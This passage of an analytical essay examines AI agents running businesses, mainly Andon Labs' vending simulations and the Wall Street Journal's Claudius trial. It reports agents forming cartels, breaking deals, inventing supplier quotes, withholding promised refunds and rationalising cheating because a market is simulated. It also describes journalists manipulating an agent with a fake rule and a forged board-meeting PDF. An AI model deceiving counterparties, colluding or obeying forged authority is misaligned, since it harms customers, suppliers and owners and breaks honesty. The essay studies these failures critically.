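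The production web scenario doesn't depend on Bayern being right about memberless companies, because the firms in Critch's story keep their boards. The boards have just told the software to stop consulting them. Bayern's fallback is a company whose members have agreed to rules that leave them powerless. This would put the same arrangement into a contract, which might make it much harder for the members to reverse.

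## What happens when AI-run businesses deal with each other

Claudius, Luna and Saul dealt almost entirely with people and human-run companies, whereas the firms in Critch's story deal mostly with one another. Andon Labs has simulated dealings between AI-run businesses on a small scale in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same site and can email, trade with and pay each other.

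Two firms are rivals if they compete for the same customers. They collude if they agree to compete less, usually by keeping prices high. They interlock only if each needs something the other supplies. If one firm disappears, a surviving rival gains customers, even if the two had been fixing prices, whereas a surviving interlocked firm loses a supplier it needs.

### Several machines on one street

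Arena keeps the main rules of Vending-Bench 2. Agents may cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually, so they get no credit for a rival's success.

TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, the agents knew their competitors were AI systems, but human names hid which model ran which machine. An agent could complain about a competitor to the site's management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and the management never acted.

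Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that the simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Claude Opus 4.8 once priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". A price war is therefore very damaging, and an agreement to avoid one is very valuable. Many real buyers would pay an extra cent for the machine nearest the door. Arena thus gives agents an unusually strong reason to fix prices and almost no reason to fear punishment.

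### The price agreements

Claude Opus 4.6 organized the first widely reported cartel in February 2026. It recruited all three competitors, including an earlier Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the fan site Claude World. The agreement set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. "My pricing coordination worked!" the model wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

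Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so. When the vending machine run by an OpenAI model was low on Kit Kats, Opus raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%, Radio Royal reports.

Opus 4.8 colluded less often. In one run it agreed to coordinate prices with two competitors and raised its main drinks by about 34%. Before agreeing, it considered whether anyone would report it and decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination. In another case it declined because colluding was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this reasoning with that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused to collude on ethical grounds. If fear of punishment stops a model from colluding, occasional fines from management would probably have prevented some of these cartels. Andon Labs could test this by replacing the automatic reply with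 a real penalty.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable proposed every price agreement. Opus accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, that comparison is only suggestive. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten.

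Fable sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the gap. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high, so the number of emails can't explain the whole gap.

In one run, Fable called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it, on the grounds that an agreement could pass as market stabilization. The quotation shows that Fable was treating the market as simulated. Petersson does not think this makes the results harmless. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. That is a fair reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show how often the same models would fix prices in a real market.

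### Breaking a deal by one cent

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July 2026 round. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

An example with invented sales figures shows why one cent was enough. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 drinks a day whatever the price. If their prices match, each sells 30, but if one machine is even a cent cheaper, it sells 80 and the other two sell 5 each.

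| Situation | Daily profit of the agent that cuts first | Daily profit of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 | $19.50 |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | 80 × $0.64 = $51.20 | 5 × $0.65 = $3.25 |
| All charge $2.14 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All have cut their prices to $1.51 | 30 × $0.01 = $0.30 | $0.30 |

Breaking the deal earns Sol an extra $31.70 on the first day. If the others only match its price on the second day, each agent earns 30 cents a day less than under the original deal, and it takes 106 days for Sol's losses to cancel its gain.

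Whether cheating is profitable depends on how the other agents respond. Once the price is $2.14, another agent can charge $2.13 and take most of the customers, and the undercutting can continue down to $1.51, where cutting another cent would leave no profit. At $1.51, Sol makes $19.20 a day less than under the deal, and its first day's gain is gone before the end of the second day of the price war.

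A price agreement can therefore last if each member believes that cheating will start a price war. Opus 4.8 seems to have acted on this logic when it warned a competitor that it and another member had "far deeper reserves" and asked the competitor to return to the agreed prices. Such threats are weaker in a simulation with a known end date, because nobody can retaliate after the last day. Real shops rarely know so far ahead when they will close, so a cartel among them could be more stable than one in Arena.

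But Sol did not wait for the end of the year. Its price cut ended Opus 5's water sales overnight, and Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day, Inc. Russia reports. Sol then complained to management about Opus and asked them to punish it, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Opus 5 suggested that each agent sell different products, which would also have limited competition. It rejected another proposed price floor because that might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Then it offered a truce in the price war while planning, according to its reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable products. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi and said nothing for a week, while Kimi lost customers to both competitors.

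### Did collusion pay?

Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus had broken 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus came second in Arena and won only the version without competitors, although the headline of the article TechFeed was summarising credited it with colluding to win the simulation.

The counts of broken agreements also need some caution. They cover all the runs, and an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Andon Labs found that Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. If Opus made 22 agreements and Kimi made two, for example, both broke half of them. Without the number of agreements each agent made, the counts of 11, two and one show which agent broke the most, but not which was most likely to break an agreement.

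Other rounds give little evidence that cartels are the best way to win. Fable 5, which started all the cartels in its five runs, finished behind both of its competitors, including GPT-5.5, which refused to take part. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with no collusion among the three. Its final balance averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok. The models differed between rounds, so the higher balances don't prove that honest competition makes everyone richer. But finding a good supplier and keeping the machine stocked appear to matter at least as much as a price agreement, which a participant may break within a day.

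The cartels are also weak partnerships. Five of the models in the July and September rounds have a score from a year without competitors, and each earned 14% to 60% more in that year. The comparison is rough, because an agent with no competitors also has fewer emails to answer. Still, it suggests that most of these agents would have been better off without the others, as one would expect of rivals.

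### A more loyal agent among the same temptations

Arena also bears on the disagreement between Christiano and Critch. When Andon Labs replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, it came fairly close to putting a more loyal agent under the same competitive pressure. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in its four games and never colluded.

This favors Christiano's remedy of building better agents. Opus 5.5 faced the same kind of market and the same passive management, but it refused to collude with its rivals and still came second.

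The comparison would be stronger if Andon Labs had changed one agent at a time and run more than four games. New models also replaced Sol and Kimi in the September round, and Opus 5.5 might have joined a cartel if its rivals had kept proposing one with attractive terms. An agent that is loyal to its owner may also still be unfair to the market. The prompt in Vending-Bench 2 told the agent that only its bank balance counted, so an owner who reads only the balance might be quite happy with a cartel.

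Critch could accept all of this and still ask which model owners would choose. GPT-6 Sol made the most money, and Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers, which earlier OpenAI models had not done. If businesses choose agents by earnings, a well-behaved model can lose customers to a less scrupulous one. This round doesn't show whether that would happen, because it's unclear whether GPT-6 Sol's lead came from lying or from better buying and selling.

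### Turning a rival into a customer

Some agents tried to supply their competitors, which is closer to interlocking than a price agreement is. Fable 5 planned to sell stock wholesale to one competitor and use the arrangement to influence its prices. It described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview make similar attempts to use supplies as leverage.

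Opus 5 went into wholesaling as well, though its instructions were to run a vending machine. It offered competitors bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail prices, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine.

Suppose a rival can buy cola elsewhere for $1.50 a bottle, and Opus offers it for $1.40 on the condition that the rival charges at least $2.20. The rival would save ten cents a bottle but lose control of its price. If Opus then charged $2.15, it would take nearly all the customers, and the rival would gain almost nothing from the discount. A sensible competitor would accept the offer only if it had trouble finding another supplier.

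The rival would depend on Opus for its stock, but Opus would not depend on the rival. If the rival closed, Opus would lose only some wholesale income and would gain the rival's customers. In the production web, by contrast, a construction firm needs materials, the materials firm needs power, and the power company needs new plants. Vending machines that all sell the same drinks and buy them from outside suppliers cannot come to depend on each other in this way.

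Still, the agents were told to increase a bank balance, not to take over the supply chain, and supplying their competitors was one way to make money. A more varied simulation could show whether they would also accept depending on others. An experimenter might give one agent the only bakery, another the only delivery van and a third the only café, let them trade for six months, and then switch one off. If the other two found replacements within a week, their businesses had traded without becoming interlocked.

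### Prices without emails and buyers in a hurry

The Arena cartels relied on messages, but stopping agents from emailing their competitors may not keep prices competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents set prices over repeated rounds in a simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and its own results, and could write notes to itself, but could not message the others. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level.

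The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. An agent that expects a rival to answer every cut with another may leave its price high without agreeing to anything. Seemingly innocent phrases in the prompt also made a considerable difference. An owner could therefore unintentionally raise prices, and a regulator searching the agents' emails would find no conspiracy.

This is better evidence on prices than Arena provides, since the researchers could repeat a simple market many times and change one thing at a time. It has less bearing on the production web, because agents that keep prices high in parallel don't depend on each other.

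Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is closer to the step Critch cares about, because its agents choose whom to buy from. It simulates a market in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses such as restaurants. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay for an offer they like. The paper reports that the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

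A bias like this would produce the preference for automated partners that Critch and Russell predicted, even if no one intended it. A caterer who replies after the lunch rush could lose the order to an agent that replies in two seconds, even with better food.

But the buyers in Magentic Marketplace gained nothing by deciding quickly. In Critch's story, speed is worth money, so competition rewards firms that value it. The buyers' tendency to take the first offer is a flaw that an owner has good reason to fix and may fix easily, for instance by telling the agent to wait for five offers. A stronger test would make delay cost the buyer money and measure how much extra it would pay for a faster reply.

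### How one program pays another

Real trade between agents also requires a way to pay, and Saul's failed cards had made paying difficult. The x402 protocol, which Sigil Wen's self-funding agents use, is meant to let a program pay without opening an account with the seller.

Its name comes from an old part of the web's rules. When a server can't find a page, it sends the error code 404. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and the web's designers reserved it for later use. With x402, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

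1. An agent requests something from a server, such as today's wholesale price of coffee.
2. The server answers with code 402 and states the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a crypto token whose value is meant to stay at one dollar.
4. It repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server has the payment checked and sends the data.

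The whole exchange can take seconds and cost a fraction of a cent, which suits small purchases of data or computing time. It also avoids many of the obstacles that Saul met, such as forms that require buyers to prove they are human. Agents that can't log in to most ordinary websites may therefore find it easier to buy from other software. This could bring AI-run firms together for a more mundane reason than the one Critch gives.

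The protocol handles only the payment. The coffee price could still be wrong, and no bank can reverse a stablecoin payment. Sol and Opus broke promises they had made by email, which faster payments would not have prevented.

### How much of the trade is real?

The number of payments made through such a protocol is a poor measure of trade between AI-run businesses. A blockchain records addresses and amounts, but not why someone paid or whether a person chose the purchase. A developer with two wallets can send one cent back and forth 10,000 times, and the blockchain will record 10,000 payments totaling $100 even though nobody has bought anything.

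Speculation causes a similar problem. If people use agents to buy a new memecoin, the payments are real, but they don't show that one business supplies another. A useful count would leave out token purchases and payments between wallets with the same owner. It would then measure how many of the remaining buyers and sellers are AI-run businesses, and how many still trade with each other after, say, three months. Even steady trade would not be interlocking if either side could replace the other the same day.

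For the real experiments, a cruder measure is how much money the agents spent. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, the seven agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions, or roughly $51 each. Model fees made up nearly 90% of the combined spending on transactions and models.

For now, an AI-run business depends most on the company that provides its model. The provider does not depend on the business in return, since losing one vending machine as a customer would barely affect it. Because the provider can close the account, people also have a simple means of control that they lack in Critch's story, though it would not work on a business running an open model on its own computer.

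Other purchases, such as those by Luna and Mona, were from ordinary companies and people. Attempts to sell to the AI-run market itself have mostly been guides and kits, such as Tally's, for people who want to set up an agent, though no one has yet made much money from running one.

If AI-run businesses begin to depend on each other, software is a likely place for it, since one agent can check another's code without any physical delivery. CodeProbe offered a service of this sort to people who had never asked for it, but an agent that writes programs all day might need one. The firm writing the code and the firm checking it could come to rely on each other quite quickly, although both would still need electricity and computers from others.

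## Whose wishes the agents serve: owners, customers or counterparties

An AI-run business can fail its owner even if it keeps every promise it makes to other firms. The agent may give in to customers, as Claudius did with its discounts. Someone may deceive the agent with a false story or a forged document. The agent may also pursue the owner's target in ways the owner would reject, such as lying to a supplier.

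These failures differ in what the agent knows. An agent that gives in knows the proper price but charges less. A misled agent acts on a false belief and might have served its owner well had it been true. An agent that lies to get a discount may fully understand the situation.

### An employee without wages

Economists call a similar conflict the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, hires someone to act on their behalf but can't watch everything that person does. (The hired person is called the agent, whether or not software is involved.) A shopkeeper on a fixed wage may give friends discounts, because the friends thank the shopkeeper and the owner bears the cost. The owner can discourage this by giving the shopkeeper a share of the profit. If the share is 20%, a $10 discount costs the shopkeeper $2. The owner can also inspect the books or threaten dismissal.

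The theory fits AI agents badly because they have no income of their own. Even if Claudius had been offered a bonus, it could not have spent it, so it would have lost nothing by giving discounts. A prompt can describe a stake in the business but cannot provide one. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned the machine, and the prompt for Vending-Bench 2, according to Andon Labs, makes the agent an employee of a company called Vendings and Stuff, but neither agent had any money to lose.

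Training influences what an AI agent does, somewhat as wages influence what an employee does. The model provider controls this training and finishes it before the shop owner starts using the agent. The owner therefore takes on a worker whose incentives, so to speak, another firm has already set.

Owners of AI-run businesses do have one advantage over other employers, because many models write out their reasoning before they act and the owner can read it. This text may leave things out, but much of what is known about why agents cheat comes from it.

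### Free snacks at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to be the first outsiders to try Claudius. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors or locks. Stern unpacked the deliveries and logged their contents, so Claudius had only the information people gave it.

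Claudius's instructions were to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* adds that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval.

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed the rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Stern then gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", making everything free for what was supposed to be one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. Claudius cut all its prices to zero, although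 the rule was obviously fake.

It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit didn't work. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The loss in Slashdot's headline is only hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

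The gap between what the owner had asked for and what the shop did grew within days, so this looks more like drift than Claudius's steady generosity in Anthropic's office did. But the shop changed when dozens more people began pressuring the agent, which is a simpler explanation than a gradual change in the agent's aims. Anthropic also wanted to see what would go wrong, as well as to make a profit.

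### The forged board meeting

After a week, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got Seymour Cash as its chief executive. Cash ended the free promotion. For a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders.

Long then gave Claudius a PDF saying that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. According to the PDF, that purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees. She also forged notes of a board meeting that named people from the Slack channel as directors. The notes said the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash. The two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the board's authority, and everything was free again.

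A customer who begs for a discount asks the agent to put the customer ahead of the owner. Long, by contrast, used documents to tell the agents that the owner no longer wanted a profit. More loyalty would not have protected the shop, because an agent that obeys its board will also obey anyone it mistakes for the board. The agents couldn't tell who was entitled to give them orders, whereas the boards in Critch's story lose control because they stop giving orders.

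Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. That might explain why it gave in after 140 messages about the Soviet Union. It explains the forgery less well, because even if Claudius had remembered every word, it would have had no list of directors to check against. Claudius had the same problem in Anthropic's office, where it had no list of people entitled to vote. An owner could require that any change to the shop's purpose come through a channel that customers can't write to. Cash and Claudius had a chat of their own, but Claudius shared the forgery there.

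The second version seems to have been harder to fool, since fooling it required forged company documents rather than just an invented rule. But Long had gained practice by then, and the model and the management had changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests models, said that the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the ones ordinary Claude users get. Few customers would write 140 messages for a free bag of chips, but some surely would for something as valuable as a PlayStation.

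### Too trusting or too suspicious

Vending-Bench 2 tests the same weakness with dishonest suppliers rather than journalists. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership", which was more than Opus 4.6's average year-end bank balance.

Poor memory may have contributed, because an agent that has lost its record of a supplier's last trick is easier to trick again. When an agent's history gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary that leaves out details. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and needed more than twice as many summaries. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. With the effort turned down one step, it did much better but still earned less than Opus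 4.7.

Another possible cause, reported by Anthropic, is that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests where the model acted as an agent, for instance against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A swindler's email and a hidden instruction both succeed when an agent gives too much weight to what a stranger has written.

Too much suspicion can also cost an agent money. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which doubted that its trading partners were genuine, ordered so little at a time and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more than other agents for the same goods. On a drink that sells for $2 and costs other agents $1, that would cut the profit from $1 to 60 cents. Andon Labs thought the model's caution only partly explained its poor result.

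### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Several Claude models instead cheated in the owner's favour. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on the fan site Claude World, summarises Andon Labs' February findings. When a simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised her a $3.50 refund but then decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

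The same model got a price cut of about 40% from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had actually been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

Andon Labs found much the same behavior in Opus 4.7, which invented quotes from other suppliers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted only real prices to suppliers. Each model received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, and GPT-5.5 paid them all.

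Opus 4.8 broke the pattern. Andon Labs found no lies to suppliers and no false promises of refunds. The model still joined some cartels, and it seemed to decline others out of fear of the consequences. That fear does little to explain its honesty with suppliers, who could hardly have punished a made-up quote.

Andon Labs reported in June that the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. Fable also reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also claimed to have better offers from other suppliers. It did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved refunds.

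By September the lies could be elaborate. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. For example, it claimed a price of $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to charge $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

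Grok 4.7 also did this, and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because language models often misremember prices.

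The table combines the behavior Andon Labs described, some of it from games with competitors, with average balances from a simulated year alone.

| Model | Treatment of suppliers | Treatment of refund requests | Balance after a year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claimed false loyalty, invented quotes | Promised a refund and didn't pay | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Invented quotes | Paid none | $10,937 |
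| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices | Paid all | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | No false promises found | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a quote | Considered not paying | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented better offers | Ignored valid complaints | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | – | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented past prices | Refused | $9,235 |
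| GPT-6 Sol | Lied, kept unpaid goods | – | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied, hid duplicate shipments | Refused most | $10,537 |

### What the owner asked for

These agents may not have failed their owner. The prompt made the bank balance the only score and, according to Claude World, told them to "do whatever it takes" to maximise it. An agent that reads this literally may conclude that its owner has allowed it to lie.

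Few real owners would mean "whatever it takes" so literally, because they have to live with the consequences. A customer who is refused a refund can dispute the payment with the bank. If the bank takes back the $3.50 and charges the shop a $15 fee, refusing has cost the shop $18.50. Suppliers may also tell each other how they were treated, and a court would hold the company responsible rather than the agent. A good employee given that instruction would probably ask whether it included lying. The agents couldn't ask, because the prompt also said that the company would provide no further help.

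The agents may also have detected that the suppliers were simulated and nobody could be hurt. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time". In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, an honest person may lie to the other players because everyone has agreed to that, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the suppliers have agreed to it. Some people would refuse to cheat even a simulated supplier for a higher score, and GPT-5.5 went a year without cheating any.

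Suspecting a test can also make a model either less honest or more honest. Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse, while Opus 4.8 wondered what punishments the designers had built in. It therefore isn't clear whether the same models would be more or less honest in a live business, and TechRepublic rightly cautions that Opus 5's result does not prove how it would behave there. But agents have also used dishonest tactics outside simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' trials, they sent false invoices to real people and ordered paid testers to make an app look popular.

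The evidence also only partly supports Christiano's side of the argument. Opus 5.5 invented its prices while running a machine alone, so it lied without pressure from a competitor. But it deceived suppliers, not its owner, and the balance it reported was real. These examples also show no sign that it drifted, since one lie came on day 6 and another on day 200 of a different run.

Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend on how easy an offence is to detect rather than on how much harm it does. Another possible explanation is that insurance fraud has a familiar name as a crime, while giving a slightly false price in an email doesn't. Anthropic could test the two explanations with an offence that has a well-known name but is almost impossible to detect.

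### Do ruthless agents earn more?

Petersson has said that the more ruthless models earned more. The main Claude Opus models fit this fairly well until the summer of 2026. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lied and set records, Opus 4.8 was honest and did badly, and Opus 5 lied and did better than any of them. But Opus 4.8 also paid swindlers and often left its machine mostly empty, so honesty was probably not the only reason it did badly. Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it lied and still earned little.

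GPT-5.5 is a mixed counterexample. It made more money than Opus 4.7 when the two competed in the Arena, but ended with $3,413 less over a year without competitors. Its refunds probably account for only a small part of that difference, since 300 refunds at $3.50 each would cost $1,050, less than a third of it.

Lies to suppliers can be worth more. If an agent would otherwise spend $8,000 a year on stock, a price cut like the one from $1.35 to $1.00 would save it about $2,070. But an honest agent might get the same price by asking a fifth wholesaler. The gain from lying is the difference between the price the agent gets by lying and the best price it could have found honestly, which the published scores don't show.

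GPT-6 Astra is a better counterexample, because it never lied and still finished about $1,100 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, which did lie. Apparently, a model that is good enough at finding suppliers doesn't need to invent them. 新智元 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken both by November, with $16,484.

All of these comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of honesty. Andon Labs could test that by adding a sentence to Opus 5.5's prompt telling it to be truthful with suppliers and pay valid refunds, then measuring how much its balance falls. Owners would have little reason to tolerate the lying if the drop were $200, but some would be tempted to leave the sentence out if it were $4,000.

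### Generous in the shop and ruthless in the simulation

In 2025, people typically complained that AI shopkeepers gave too much away, and in 2026 that they cheated. This change doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming steadily more ruthless.

The models' conduct shows no steady trend from one release to the next. Among Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 chose an honest strategy, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceived, Opus 4.8 apparently didn't, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 deceived again. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied about prices. OpenAI's models were Andon Labs' example of good conduct until GPT-6 Sol.

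Some of these changes could be due to chance. Andon Labs usually runs a model five or six times, and a model that lies in one run out of four would get through five runs without lying about 24% of the time. Reviewers could also miss deception, because a single run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, more than anyone could read.

Still, chance can hardly explain why one model paid hundreds of refunds and another paid none, and the profit instruction can't explain it if both received the same one. Most of the difference must come from how the companies trained their models. Andon Labs suspects reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a false quote helped a model finish a practice negotiation, training would make false quotes more likely. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see the practice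 tasks. Opus 5.5 strictly refused to collude but lied casually, which suggests that training can remove one kind of misconduct and leave a closely related one in place.

TechFeed noted an apparent contradiction between two reports on Opus 5. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models, and five days later Andon Labs reported that the model had invented offers and broken truces. Both can be right, because a model that rarely deceives anyone in standard test conversations may do so often when its job is to bargain for a year.

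The setting seems to matter at least as much as the model's age. Fable 5 lied to a supplier in Andon Labs' June tests. In July, the same model, managing Andon Market as Luna, readily forgave an employee for opening late. Sonnet 4.5 stuck to its principles in the simulation, but in the newsroom it gave away the stock because of a forged PDF.

Agents in both the newsroom and the simulation were told to make a profit, so that instruction can't be the whole cause of ruthlessness. In the simulation, the agent was also told that only the balance would count, and there was no newsroom full of people who could argue with it all day. Andon Labs could find out which of these differences matters more by giving Luna the benchmark's instructions in a simulated shop, with simulated employees who arrive late and give good excuses.

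## Measuring the human work behind a business called autonomous

Petersson said that Andon Labs had to sign the lease for Luna's shop, but that Luna otherwise "has full autonomy", according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist, as quoted by Slashdot. The two accounts may be compatible, because Petersson was talking about who makes the decisions and the clerk about who does the work.

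### Five kinds of human input

People can set up a business, approve the agent's decisions, carry them out, fix the agent's mistakes, and cover the business's losses. Each of these needs its own measure, because an owner can reduce one by increasing another. An owner who stops approving purchases will probably spend more time returning them.

| Human input | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
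| Setting up | Hours of work before opening | How much a short instruction can decide |
| Approving | Share of decisions that a person approved in advance | The stakes, and whether the person ever refuses |
| Carrying out | Hours of labor per week | Decisions that workers make on the spot |
| Repairing | Interventions per week | The effect of each one, and mistakes nobody noticed |
| Paying | Subsidy per dollar of revenue | Why the owner keeps paying |

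The number of hours people spend setting up a business is a poor measure of how much the setup matters. Andon Labs spent three days building the first Claudius, but that figure excludes the earlier work on Vending-Bench, whose code it reused. The line about hiring in Luna's instructions took seconds to write but shaped the whole shop. An outsider therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the number of hours.

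The share of decisions that a person approves can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month and a person approves 20 of them, or 2%. If those 20 include $8,000 of the month's $10,000 in purchases, the person approved 80% of the spending. How often the person says no also matters, because someone who approves everything may add only delay.

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) points out that Luna can't stock shelves, open the store or stop shoplifters. Human chief executives rarely do these things either. If a shop pays its clerks out of its revenue, their labor is an ordinary cost and is little evidence against the claim that the agent manages the business. Their labor matters more for the end of Critch's story, where the firms need no people at all. But clerks also use their judgment, and the one who spoke to IEEE Spectrum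 sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

A count of repairs gives a password reset the same weight as a hint that changes a decision, such as the leading question that moved Luna from a warning to a dismissal. The count can also fall because staff have stopped checking on the agent, so it should be reported with the hours they spent monitoring it.

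The subsidy per dollar of revenue is

(all costs − revenue) ÷ revenue

A shop that costs $300 to run and takes in $100 needs a subsidy of $2 for every dollar of sales. Most new shops lose money for a while, and some owners want something other than profit. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, the start-up behind it. A clerk told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales and were just seeing what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Labs may therefore consider the subsidy well spent even if the shop never makes a profit.

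### What autonomy scales leave out

Several researchers have published scales for the autonomy of AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and switch the agent off.

Assigning a single level works well for one kind of task, but a business involves many kinds at once, and one level for the whole business would hide the differences between them. Andon Labs acted as operator when it signed the lease and as approver when it reviewed the dismissal. By Luna's account, nobody approved its orders for tinned seafood, which would make Andon Labs an observer for that task.

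*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) instead ranks systems by how much control the model has over a program. At the top level, the model can write and run new code without human involvement. Auto-GPT came close to this in 2023 if its user turned off the approvals, though it was very bad at business. This scale helps in judging what an agent could do if something went wrong, but it can't show whether the agent is managing a firm competently.

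*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code to assess the agent's possible impact and the human oversight built into it. Without running the agent, an inspector could find out whether purchases above $80 need approval. But the code wouldn't show that someone wrote to the agent on Slack every afternoon.

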